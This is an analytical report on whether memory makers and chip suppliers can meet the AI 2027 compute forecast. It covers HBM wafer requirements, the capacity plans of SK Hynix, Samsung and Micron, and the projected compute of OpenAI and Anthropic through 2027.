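The area of an HBM4 die is less certain. Epoch AI's footprint for a stack works out at 121 mm². At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, 24 gigabits would need 150 mm². The formula used for logic dies gives about 500 memory dies per wafer at the smaller size and 400 at the larger. The wafer count is then:

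DRAM wafers = stacks × 12 ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × stack yield)

| | 82M stacks | 93M stacks |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafers, 121 mm² dies | 3.5M | 4.0M |
| DRAM wafers, 150 mm² dies | 4.4M | 5.0M |

These figures use the 64% die yield and the 87% stack yield, and correspond to 290,000 to 420,000 wafers per month throughout the year. The forecast therefore requires at least four times as many memory wafers as logic wafers for the accelerators themselves (about 730,000), not counting the logic die at the bottom of each memory stack.

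A manufacturer's HBM capacity usually means its capacity for making through-silicon vias, because via-making tools are the main thing it must add to convert an ordinary DRAM line to HBM. The top die in each stack has no vias, so the via capacity needed is one-twelfth lower than the total wafer requirement, at about 270,000 to 380,000 wafers per month.

Chip designers can reduce the number of wafers needed by using shorter stacks. An eight-high stack has a third fewer dies than a twelve-high one and a better yield, so it takes 37% less wafer capacity. If every accelerator made in 2027 used eight-high HBM4, the 93 million stacks would need about 2.5 million wafers at the smaller die size, instead of 4.0 million, but would hold only 2.2 billion gigabytes. The H100e count would not change, because the unit doesn't count memory, but the chips would be worse at running large models.

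This can't be true of most of the year's Nvidia chips, because Rubin has 288 gigabytes. It is more likely for processors that cloud companies design themselves, since TrendForce reports that several of them are considering less memory for their next generation. TrendForce also thinks Nvidia puts faster memory in Rubin Ultra ahead of shipping more GPUs, so an HBM shortage would not necessarily lead Nvidia to spread the same memory over more chips.

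## What SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron plan to make

The accelerators sold in 2027 would need about 3.3 billion gigabytes of HBM, or 93 million stacks of 36 gigabytes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would have to make nearly all of it between early November 2026 and early November 2027. All three reported record results in autumn 2026 and gave guidance for the following year, mostly in terms of orders, spending and percentages. Converting that guidance into gigabytes involves more guesswork than the conversions for logic wafers or packaging.

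### SK Hynix

SK Hynix's main addition for 2027 is M15X, a fab in Cheongju, South Korea. The company plans to bring it to full capacity by the end of 2026 to make more HBM4, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). That timing suits the forecast well, because the fab would run at full capacity for about ten of the twelve months that count toward it.

SK Hynix was still shipping more HBM3E than HBM4 in the third quarter of 2026, but it expects HBM4 to lead in both volume and revenue in the fourth (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). 권 and 박 (2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*) report that HBM4 yields had beaten the company's plan and that it had raised its target. The estimate of 4.0 million DRAM wafers for 93 million stacks, at the smaller die size, assumes that 64% of HBM dies work. A 75% yield would reduce it to 3.4 million.

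SK Hynix describes its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, although customers are still negotiating for some of that supply. Long-term agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix has already agreed volumes and prices for HBM in 2027.

A full order book means that SK Hynix can sell what it makes, but doesn't show how much it will make. The company also says customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply. Some of them are probably asking Samsung and Micron for the same memory, so the actual excess demand may be smaller.

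One response to the shortage is to use shorter stacks. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of the October call, reports that, according to management, customers want to build more accelerators from a limited supply, and fewer layers give them more stacks from the same total memory. SK Hynix's plans allow for some customers to move from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E. An HBM4E die holds a third more, so the shorter stack would hold 32 gigabytes instead of 36. If every accelerator in the forecast made that change, 93 million stacks would need 744 million working dies instead of 1.1 billion. HBM4E arrives too late for most of the year's chips, but designers could use it to stretch the supply in the second half.

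SK Hynix expects its capital spending to be significantly higher in 2027 than in 2026. Some of it will go to the company's first fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, which starts up during 2027 and so can add only a little output that year. The company is building the shells of its new fabs early, but it will open the cleanrooms in stages and adjust equipment deliveries to demand. Management warned that more investment and fabs do not necessarily mean more supply, because advanced memory takes more processing and each new generation of manufacturing adds fewer bits per wafer than earlier ones did.

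### Samsung

Samsung has sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027 and is still receiving requests for more. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, reports that the company settled those sales at its target prices. Samsung also aimed to match its DRAM market share in HBM in the second half of 2026, and it believes it did so in the third quarter.

The recent growth came from HBM4. Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled between the second and third quarters, to 60% of its HBM revenue. If sales of older HBM had held steady, total HBM revenue would have risen by at least two-thirds in three months. The actual increase was probably smaller, because Samsung likely made less HBM3E as it made more HBM4. Part of the increase also came from higher prices.

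Samsung may now be the largest HBM supplier by revenue. 권 and 박 mention an analyst estimate from Bernstein that it overtook SK Hynix in HBM sales in the third quarter. SK Hynix could still have shipped more gigabytes, because HBM4 costs more per gigabyte than HBM3E and made up a larger part of Samsung's sales than of SK Hynix's.

Samsung plans to start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and increase it in the second half. HBM4E won't raise output as much as its larger capacity suggests. Samsung says the dies are bigger than their predecessors and need more metal wiring steps, so each wafer gives fewer dies and takes longer to make.

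Samsung's capital budget for 2026 is 84.4 trillion won, up from 52.7 trillion in 2025 (鲍, 2026, *三星电子Q3营收再创新高，季度营业利润首次破百万亿韩元，但净利仍低于预期*). Chips account for 76.8 trillion won of it, or about $58 billion, nearly as much as TSMC plans to spend. But the chip budget also pays for flash memory and for Samsung's foundry business, including a new plant in Texas, so it is only a loose guide to HBM. Machines that Samsung installs in existing buildings at Pyeongtaek, its large memory site, can add HBM in time for 2027, but buildings it begins now can't. Samsung expects supply to stay tight in 2028 because companies need time to build fabs, install equipment and start production.

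Samsung also makes the logic die at the bottom of each of its HBM4 stacks, using its own 4-nanometre process. It reports that this die has the best yields its foundry business has ever had, which removes one possible cause of delay.

### Micron

Micron is the smallest of the three and gives the most detail about its plants. By December 2025 it had sold its entire HBM supply for 2026. By June 2026 it was shipping HBM4 in high volume for its main customer's platform (Micron, 2026, *Micron executes transformational Strategic Customer Agreements*), and it expected volume production of HBM4E in 2027. According to 鲍's transcript of the September 2026 earnings call, Micron had agreements for most of its 2027 HBM, at much higher prices than the year before. Customers had committed to more than 75% of its total output for 2027.

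Three of its sites start producing in time to matter, at least in principle:

- Singapore: a plant for stacking and testing HBM, with first output in early 2027
- Tongluo, Taiwan: meaningful product shipments from mid-2027
- Idaho: the first of two new DRAM fabs, with first wafers in mid-2027

Of these, the Singapore plant matters most to the forecast. Micron said in *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that the plant would contribute from 2027, and a year later work on the cleanroom was ahead of schedule. But the plant can't add to the supply of memory dies, so Micron must still find the DRAM wafers elsewhere. Idaho will contribute almost nothing before November 2027, because new fabs typically take several quarters after their first wafers to add noticeably to supply. Micron's second Idaho fab and its Hiroshima expansion start in 2028 and its New York fab in 2030, all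 too late to affect the forecast.

Micron planned in December 2025 to spend about $20 billion on plant and equipment in its fiscal year 2026, which ended in early September. Its cash flow figures imply that it spent about $27 billion after government incentives. It plans another $25 billion for the first half of fiscal 2027 and more for the second half. Most of the increase will go into buildings instead of equipment, so the extra spending will mainly raise output from 2028.

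Micron may also choose to make less HBM than it could. According to *手握千亿美元保底长单！美光CEO*, 杨宸's account of the June call, the company aims to keep its share of the HBM market in line with its share of the DRAM market so that it can also supply customers in other markets. Samsung has described a similar target.

### From Micron's market projection to gigabytes

Micron gave the most explicit forecast of the three companies, in dollars. Its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) projected that the HBM market would grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, reaching $100 billion two years earlier than Micron had previously expected. That is growth of 42% a year, which would put the market at about $50 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2027.

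The conversion to gigabytes depends almost entirely on price:

| Price per gigabyte | HBM bought with $70 billion in 2027 |
|---|---|
| $15 (low estimate for 2025) | 4.7B gigabytes |
| $18 (high estimate for 2025) | 3.9B gigabytes |
| $53 (Bernstein's warning for HBM4) | 1.3B gigabytes |

The last row can't be right as a forecast of supply, since the industry sold 1.9 billion to 2.3 billion gigabytes in 2025 and has expanded since. Micron probably made its projection before the steepest price rises, and the market will likely be worth far more than $70 billion in 2027. The projection is more useful as a growth rate. Growth of 42% in dollars would mean 42% growth in gigabytes if prices had stayed at their 2025 level, but only 29% if Micron had assumed that prices would rise 10% a year.

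Forecasts for DRAM as a whole avoid the price problem because the companies give them in bits. In December 2025, Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by about 20% in 2026, and by September 2026 it had raised this to about 25%. SK Hynix expects achievable DRAM demand to grow at about the same rate in 2027. Micron expects HBM demand to grow faster than demand for ordinary DRAM through 2028. Since customers have already bought nearly everything the suppliers can make, 25% a year is a reasonable low estimate for HBM growth.

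### Combined supply against the requirement

The table combines the three suppliers by applying different growth rates to the whole HBM market in 2025. In each range, the lower figure assumes a 2025 price of $18 a gigabyte and the higher one assumes $15. The last two columns count only HBM made in time for chips sold in 2027, and subtract 3% for other customers, their share in the last quarter of 2025.

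| Growth in HBM output | Made in 2026 (gigabytes) | Made in 2027 (gigabytes) | Available for 2027's chips (gigabytes) | As 36-gigabyte stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% a year, as for all DRAM | 2.4B–2.9B | 3.0B–3.6B | 2.8B–3.4B | 79M–95M |
| 42% a year, Micron's projection at constant prices | 2.8B–3.3B | 3.9B–4.7B | 3.6B–4.3B | 100M–120M |
| 65% a year, Dean's rate | 3.2B–3.8B | 5.3B–6.4B | 4.8B–5.7B | 132M–159M |

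At 25% growth, the supply for 2027 ranges from 14% below the required 3.3 billion gigabytes to 4% above it, depending on the price. At 42% growth, it is sufficient at either price. The cautious requirement of 4.0 billion gigabytes, which allows for designers building up inventory, assumes a price of $15. At that price, the supply in the second row is 4.3 billion gigabytes, which is enough.

The forecast requires HBM output to grow by 23% to 35% a year from its 2025 level, or about 37% if chip designers keep adding to their inventories as they did that year. This is much less than Dean's 65%, mainly because the industry started from a higher base. Output would have to grow by only 38% a year to go from the 12.5 million H100-sized dies of 2025 to 24 million.

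The forecast requires 2.3 billion to 2.8 billion gigabytes of memory in 2026, which even 25% growth would roughly cover. Chips totaling roughly 30 million H100e are likely to be sold that year. If half of that total comes from chips with as much memory as a B300 and half from chips with as much as a B200, they contain about 2.9 billion gigabytes. Up to 0.5 billion of this could have come from memory Nvidia already held in January. Actual use in 2026 therefore seems consistent with growth of 25%, and perhaps 42%, but gives little support for 65%.

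The comparison in wafers is rougher. Assuming the same die sizes and yields as for the 2027 requirement, HBM production used 195,000 to 290,000 DRAM wafers per month in 2025. Supplying 93 million stacks in 2027 would take 330,000 to 420,000 per month. The three companies would therefore have to add another 100,000 to 175,000 wafers per month over two years, by converting ordinary DRAM lines or equipping new ones. Raising die yield from 64% to 75% would reduce that by 50,000 to 60,000.

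M15X, Samsung's expansion and converted lines could plausibly supply the rest, but the companies' statements don't show how many wafers each source will provide, so the growth rates are better evidence.

### What the 2026 shortage says about Dean's growth rate

Dean's rate is based on a yearly doubling, which is close to the HBM market's growth in 2025. But HBM was then growing from a small base, and memory makers could make more of it by converting a modest part of their ordinary DRAM lines.

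That gets harder as HBM grows. Suppose, for illustration, that HBM uses a fifth of all DRAM wafers and that the total number of wafers stays the same. The table shows what happens to ordinary DRAM if output per wafer doesn't improve.

| Growth in HBM | HBM's share of wafers after one year | After two years | Left for ordinary DRAM after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% a year | 28% | 38% | 62% |
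| 65% a year | 33% | 54% | 46% |

At Dean's rate, ordinary DRAM would fall from 80% of wafers to less than half in two years, though new fabs and denser memory would offset some of the loss. Phones, computers, cars and AI data centres all use ordinary DRAM. Micron expects server shipments to grow by a high-teens percentage in both 2026 and 2027, and those servers need a lot of ordinary memory alongside the HBM in their accelerators. An AI company with first claim on every wafer would therefore still want some of them used for ordinary DRAM.

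The price rises of 2026 show how slowly supply responds. In the latest quarter, revenue was 4.3 times its level a year earlier at SK Hynix, 4.8 times at Micron and 5.3 times in Samsung's memory business. DRAM shipments were growing by about 25% a year. If the companies' total volumes grew at a similar rate, average prices rose to roughly three and a half to four times their previous level, though the revenue includes flash memory and a changing mix of products. Higher prices gave memory makers a strong reason to produce more during the year, but Micron's estimate of the industry's growth for 2026 rose by only about five percentage points between December and September.

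High prices for ordinary DRAM also weaken the incentive to make HBM. At Micron's three-to-one trade ratio, HBM must sell for three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5 to earn the same revenue from a wafer, and for more than that to cover the cost of stacking. Before stacking costs, HBM at $18 per gigabyte earns more per wafer only if DDR5 sells for less than $6, and HBM at $53 only if DDR5 sells for less than about $17.70.

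Micron includes HBM in its cloud memory business. That business had a gross margin of 58% in the quarter ending in May 2025, compared with 24% in the business that sells to phone and computer makers. A year later the phone and computer business had the higher margin, at 87% compared with 83%. The cloud business also sells conventional DRAM, so its margin is an imperfect measure of HBM's. But Micron said in September 2026 that HBM still earned less than conventional DRAM, although higher prices for 2027 would narrow the gap.

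Dean's growth rate of 65% a year therefore looks too high for memory after 2025. The error barely affects the 2027 forecast, because so much memory was already in production by the end of 2025. It would matter more in a forecast that extended the same rate to 2028, when that higher base would no longer offset it.

### Contracts and new fabs

The suppliers argue that long-term contracts will let them expand more than they would have risked before. Memory companies have historically built fabs when prices were high, then lost money when the fabs all opened together and created a glut. Micron's new agreements require customers to pay for the agreed volumes whether or not they take them. By September 2026, Micron had signed 26 of these agreements, worth about $150 billion in future revenue, and customers had backed them with $32 billion of financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. Samsung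 had signed long-term contracts with 10 large customers and was negotiating with 10 more. It wants such contracts to cover 60 to 70% of its capacity in 2030.

This is a good argument for more memory at the end of the decade, but a weaker one for 2027, because the companies aren't short of money. In its latest quarter alone, Micron had $33.2 billion of cash left after capital spending, more than it plans to invest over the next six months. The limits on production are cleanroom space and the time needed to build it. Micron was already warning in December 2025 that cleanrooms were taking longer to build in every region.

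The contracts help the forecast more by limiting what suppliers can do with their existing capacity. A company that has agreed HBM volumes and prices for 2027 can't easily move those wafers to DDR5 if DDR5 becomes more profitable during the year. However, 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*, reports that SK Hynix will use the capacity outside its long-term agreements flexibly as the market changes. Most of that flexibility probably concerns other kinds of memory, since SK Hynix has also settled its HBM volumes for 2027.

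### Enough memory, with less to spare

The three suppliers can probably make enough HBM for the AI 2027 compute forecast. That requires HBM to grow somewhat faster than DRAM as a whole, as Micron expects, and SK Hynix's added capacity at M15X will be running for most of the relevant period. The margin is smaller than for packaging. If HBM grew by only 25% a year and the 2025 price was $18, memory would limit the year's output to about 52 million H100e instead of 60 million, assuming designers kept the same amount of memory on each chip. They could recover some of the lost output by using shorter stacks.

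Whether Samsung meets its plans matters most. Its memory revenue is about a third larger than SK Hynix's and nearly twice Micron's, so it has the most ordinary DRAM capacity to convert to HBM, and the most to gain from not converting it. SK Hynix's growth depends largely on a fab that is almost at full capacity, while Samsung's depends more on how it divides its production lines among products and on a new generation of HBM that it has yet to mass-produce.

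Suppose Samsung makes 40% of the world's HBM. If its output in 2027 matched 2026 while SK Hynix and Micron each grew by 25%, the total would rise from about 2.9 billion gigabytes to 3.3 billion, just enough for the forecast. If Samsung instead moved a fifth of its HBM production to ordinary DRAM, the total would be about 3.1 billion, 7% less than the forecast requires. That is unlikely because Samsung's order book for 2027 is sold out, but trouble with HBM4E could cause the same shortfall.

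## The leading developer's share of the chips

In December 2027 one company would be using 15 to 20 million of the world's 100 million H100e. Dean takes OpenAI as the example. Its average use rises from 250,000 H100e in 2024 to 1 million in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. It then climbs every quarter in 2027, from 7 million to 9, 12 and finally 15 million. OpenAI had about 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2024, and the forecast gives a new share for each period in which the leader trains a model:

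| Period | World stock (H100e) | Leader's share | Leader's computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 – May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 0.6M |
| July 2025 – February 2026 | 18M | 9% | 1.6M |
| April 2026 – March 2027 | 38M | 14% | 5.3M |
| March – August 2027 | 60M | 16% | 9.6M |
| August – December 2027 | 80M | 18% | 14.4M |

In the forecast, the leader's computing power grows about 3.4x a year, because the world's stock grows 2.25x and the leader's share of it grows 1.5x. Dean is unsure there will be a single leader, and says the projection could describe any of the top one to three companies.

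### Renting and owning

These figures cover the chips a company uses, most of which belong to someone else. Dean expects the leader to start building its own data centres in late 2026 and to own about 6% of the world's computing power by the end of 2027, at a cost of about $90 billion, or $15,000 per H100e. It would rent the rest of the chips it uses from companies such as Microsoft.

So far the leading developers own much less than that. Cloud companies own nearly all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At Dean's 2026 cost of $20,000 per H100e, that would have bought about 24,000 H100e. Anthropic had also signed $321.4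 billion of leases that had not yet started.

Anthropic began setting up its own data centres in autumn 2026, about when Dean expected the leading developer to, but it is leasing them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the computing power for five years.

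A chip takes the same wafer capacity to make whoever owns it, but a developer can grow without new chips by renting existing ones. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100e that xAI had been using itself. That raised Anthropic's share of the world's computing power without requiring any new chips from TSMC. The next calculation assumes that all of the leader's growth in 2027 comes from chips made for that year, so it probably overstates how much the leader needs from the factories.

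### Components for the 2027 increase

At a 14% share, the leader would have 5.6 million of the forecast's 40 million H100e at the end of 2026. Reaching 15 to 20 million a year later would take roughly 10 to 14 million more. That is 17 to 24% of the 57.6 million H100e that TSMC has to supply in 2027.

The table applies those percentages to the main estimates for the whole forecast: 730,000 leading-edge wafers, 1.08 million CoWoS wafers and 93 million HBM stacks. For capacity, it uses TSMC's N3 output at its third-quarter 2026 rate, CoWoS growth to 200,000 wafers per month by the end of 2027, and HBM growth of 42% a year.

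| Component | For 10M H100e | For 14M H100e | Planned capacity | Leader's share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 127,000 | 177,000 | 2.2M–2.6M | 5–8% |
| CoWoS wafers | 188,000 | 263,000 | 1.85M | 10–14% |
| HBM stacks | 16M | 23M | 100M–120M | 13–23% |

The leader would need a larger share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than of any other input, because HBM has little use outside AI chips and the least spare capacity. If HBM output grew by only 25% a year, the leader would need 17 to 29% of it. The figure for logic wafers is low partly because it leaves out server processors and networking chips. With the larger allowance of 1.6 million wafers for the whole forecast, the leader would need 11 to 18% of N3 output.

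The leader also needs its chips early. To average 15 million H100e in the fourth quarter, it must have about that many running by mid-November. If installation takes three months, its suppliers must have bought them by mid-August, when the world stock in the forecast would be about 71 million. The leader would then need 21% of all the chips sold by then, compared with 15% of the December stock.

### The forecast's inference chip

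In the story, the leader uses about 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, mostly on a chip of its own design. Dean made up this chip to estimate how many copies of an AI model could run and how fast. It has as much silicon as 60 H100s and supplies 100 H100e. Its 17.8 terabytes of memory are in 360 HBM stacks, which sit directly on top of the processor instead of beside it. At about 121 mm² each, the stacks would cover roughly nine-tenths of the silicon, so they would at least fit.

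By the fourth quarter of 2027, the leader would have the equivalent of 10,000 of these chips for its AI researchers. Those would need 3.6 million stacks of HBM, or 3 to 4% of planned output. Rubin chips with the same total compute, 1 million H100e, would need about 1.6 million stacks.

The table lists 17.8 terabytes of memory for the chip, but a footnote gives each of its 360 stacks 24 gigabytes, which adds up to only 8.6 terabytes. The table is probably right. The footnote describes stacks of 12 HBM4E dies, and each die holds about 4 gigabytes, so a stack should hold 48 gigabytes and the chip 17.3 terabytes. Dean's cost estimate also fits the larger figure. He expects the chip to cost about $400,000 to make, most of it for memory. At $18 a gigabyte, 17.8 terabytes would cost $320,000, while the smaller amount would cost only $156,000.

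At Bernstein's $53 a gigabyte, however, the memory would cost about $940,000, more than the $600,000 Dean allows for the finished chip and its server. The leader might still want the chip, because it has 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, and bandwidth usually limits how fast a model runs. But the leader couldn't use the design for much of its growth, because supplying 10 million H100e this way would take 1.8 billion gigabytes, or 41 to 49% of the memory available for 2027's chips.

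A chip that supplies 100 H100e from 60 H100-sized dies has a performance density of 1.67, well below the 2.4 that Dean expects of the average chip in 2027. He raised that estimate from the trend value of 2.2 mainly because of specialised inference chips. If those chips resemble this one, they should lower the average instead, and 2.2 would be the safer assumption.

### OpenAI and Anthropic up to the end of 2026

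OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to H100e by assuming that OpenAI's new chips matched Nvidia's sales mix at the time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares the result with estimates for four other developers:

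| Developer | Computing power used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25M–2.19M |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01M–2.55M |
| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84M–1.72M |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61M–1.64M |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62M | 0.55M–0.70M |

The forecast was very accurate for 2025. It put the leading developer at about 1.6 million H100e around the end of the year. If OpenAI's computing power grew steadily from 0.39 million H100e at the end of 2024, it averaged 0.9 million over 2025, compared with the forecast's 1 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million at the end of the year, so the estimate of OpenAI's computing power doesn't depend entirely on the disclosed gigawatts. OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over DeepMind, but DeepMind's range is wide because Google doesn't disclose how much of its computing power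 DeepMind gets.

Estimates for later years are in gigawatts, and converting them to H100e depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI puts an H100 at 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, the Blackwell version that Nvidia sells in large racks, uses 2,090 watts and supplies 2.53 H100e, which works out to 826 watts per H100e. Dean expected Rubin to need about 550 watts per H100e. That may be too low, since his figure for the B200 is about a fifth below Epoch AI's for the GB200.

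In May 2026 Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. Adding 3.1 to 4.1 GW of Blackwell chips to its existing ones would give OpenAI 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e, compared with 5.6 million for the leading developer in the AI 2027 forecast.

The leading developer's average over 2026 is probably a little below the forecast's 4 million H100e. Steady growth to 5.5 or 6.7 million gives an average of 3.3 to 3.7 million. OpenAI's planned spending suggests a lower figure. It planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which would rent 2.8 million H100e for a year at the roughly $2 per H100e-hour it paid in 2025. Dean expected the leader to get its 4 million for only $30 billion.

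The outside forecasts look too high for Anthropic. 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's amended filing for its stock market listing, puts the company's compute at more than 3.5 GW at the end of 2026, with a goal of doubling that in 2027. The summary is AI-generated, but its cost figures allow a rough check. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on chips, power and data centres in the third quarter, which would pay for about 2.2 million H100e at $2 per H100e-hour. The 3.5 GW figure implies 3.0 to 3.7 million H100e at the end of 2026. If Anthropic grew to that from 1.19 million at the end of 2025, it would have had 2.1 to 2.4 million in the middle of the third quarter, which is consistent with its spending.

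### Plans for 2027

OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 GW at the end of the year. The leading developer in the AI 2027 scenario has 10 GW. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* reports that OpenAI also told investors Anthropic would reach 7 to 8 GW before the end of 2027. OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small, but Anthropic's own goal of doubling 3.5 GW gives a similar figure of 7 GW.

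The table converts these plans to H100e. The low figures for 2027 assume new chips need as much power per H100e as the GB200, and the high figures use Dean's 550 watts. Anthropic's low figure for 2026 also assumes its chips are no more efficient on average than in 2025, when about half of its power went to Amazon's less efficient Trainium2.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
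| Forecast's leader | 1.6M | 5.6M | 15M–20M (10 GW) |
| OpenAI | 1.7M (1.9 GW) | 5.5M–6.7M (5–6 GW) | 14M–18M (12 GW) |
| Anthropic | 1.2M (1.4 GW) | 3.0M–3.7M (3.5 GW) | 7M–10M (7 GW) |

OpenAI's plans are therefore about what the forecast needs, while Anthropic's would leave the company at most about a year behind it. The scenario's 10 GW is too low for its own chip count, because the leader would still be running Hopper and Blackwell chips, which use more power. Fifteen million H100e would need 10 to 13 GW, and 20 million would need at least 13 GW. These conversions assume the companies' gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment. If they also include cooling and other overheads, the H100e figures would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

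Broadcom, which develops processors with Google and OpenAI, has plans to supply Anthropic that look larger than those Anthropic has described. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom expects to deliver 1 GW of Google's TPUs to Anthropic in 2026 and another 5 GW in 2027, and that a further 10 GW could follow in 2028. In April, Anthropic (2026) had said only that "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity would start to come online in 2027. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says the 2027 TPU is at least comparable to Rubin. If it needs 550 to 826 watts per H100e, 5 GW would add 6 to 9 million H100e, or 10 to 15% of the output AI 2027 forecasts for that year.

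Adding Broadcom's 5 GW to the 3.5 GW from 2026 gives 8.5 GW, which exceeds Anthropic's target before counting any chips from Nvidia, Amazon or AMD. The delay between shipping and installation probably explains the excess. Tan said that Broadcom could ship more than it was forecasting, but that he worried about whether customers could install the chips on time. Broadcom expects to ship roughly 30 GW over two years, and he said customers might not have installed all of it by the end of that period. Broadcom's figures are therefore good evidence of how many components Anthropic will take up in 2027, but weaker evidence of how much capacity it will have running that December.

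OpenAI has its own Broadcom chip, Jalapeño, which Tan expects to account for 1.3 GW in 2027, so most of OpenAI's growth that year will have to come from other chips. Futurum Research's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* (2026) gives more than 5 GW for Jalapeño in fiscal 2028. Jalapeño is the closest chip to the forecast's inference chip and is arriving on about the schedule Dean expected, but Tan compares it to ordinary accelerators rather than to anything with 360 stacks of memory.

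### Getting priority when everything is sold out

Most of the HBM for 2027 is already sold and packaging is scarce, so a developer that wants a fifth of the year's chips has to get them from supply that other companies have largely reserved.

AI developers usually rent chips from cloud companies, which buy them from designers such as Nvidia and Broadcom. The designers order wafers and packaging from TSMC. Nvidia disclosed in its annual filing that a meaningful amount of its revenue came indirectly from an AI company that bought cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI.

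A developer gets priority mainly by committing a lot of money early. Cloud companies can borrow against these commitments to buy chips, and chip designers can place larger orders with TSMC. Memory makers also want commitments, such as the cash deposits that back Micron's long-term agreements. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, came to approximately $895.4 billion in early November, according to Rijo's account of the filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives a slightly higher total eight days later, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026.

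Developers pay more for computing power they need at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term contracts, which the company said cost significantly more than comparable multi-year ones. This was one of the two main reasons for its operating loss.

Suppliers also help finance the computing. Broadcom has arranged financing with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone for more than 20 GW of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion, in June, was for Anthropic's first gigawatt. Forlini reports potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom says it has secured enough supply to double its AI chip revenue to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027, and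 that demand is higher still. But it doesn't supply the memory, so a shortage of HBM could still delay its customers.

Using chips from several designers also helps, because each designer reserves its own capacity at TSMC. If the leader used only Nvidia chips, its 188,000 to 263,000 CoWoS wafers would be 16 to 22% of the 1.2 million projected for Nvidia in 2027. A developer that can also use chips from Google, Amazon and AMD needs less from each. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work among all four designers' chips, and Forkast reports that AMD will supply it with 2 GW of accelerators starting in the first half of 2027. Using several designers' chips doesn't increase the industry's total supply, since all four designers depend on the same TSMC lines and the same three memory makers.

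Anthropic warns in its filing that the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, could put their own need for chips first. Dean forecasts that Google will devote 90% of its computing power to developing advanced AI by the end of 2027, up from about 30%. In 2025 about half of Google's AI computing power went to its cloud business, so Google could hardly reach 90% without taking chips away from its cloud customers, including Anthropic.

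### How long a leader can outgrow the industry

OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI points out that a developer can keep growing faster than the total only while other companies hold most of the chips. In its example, the top two developers together start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow 33% faster than the total. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the factories allow, unless the whole industry speeds up. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining 4x annual growth from there would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

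A single developer with 15 to 20% of the chips is well short of that limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, and their plans for 2027 add up to 21 to 28% of a stock of 100 million. If a developer's share grew at Dean's rate of 1.5x a year, it would take four more years to go from 20% to 100%.

As a group, the leading developers are closer to the limit. Dean gives OpenAI a 20% share at the end of 2027, xAI 12%, Google's advanced AI work 16% and Meta's 6%, which totals 54% before counting Anthropic. If the group's share also grew 1.5x a year, it would reach 100% by the middle of 2029. The developers would start competing for the same chips well before then, and Dean expects growth in chip production to have slowed by that point.

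Even in 2027, the leader's growth depends mostly on new production. Its stock grows 2.7x to 3.6x, from 5.6 million H100e to between 15 and 20 million, and growth in the world stock accounts for a factor of 2.5. If the factories fell behind, the leader could partly compensate by outbidding others for existing chips, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. With a world stock of 80 million H100e, for example, it would need a 19% share to have 15 million and a 25% share to have 20 million.

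## How far the result depends on the assumptions

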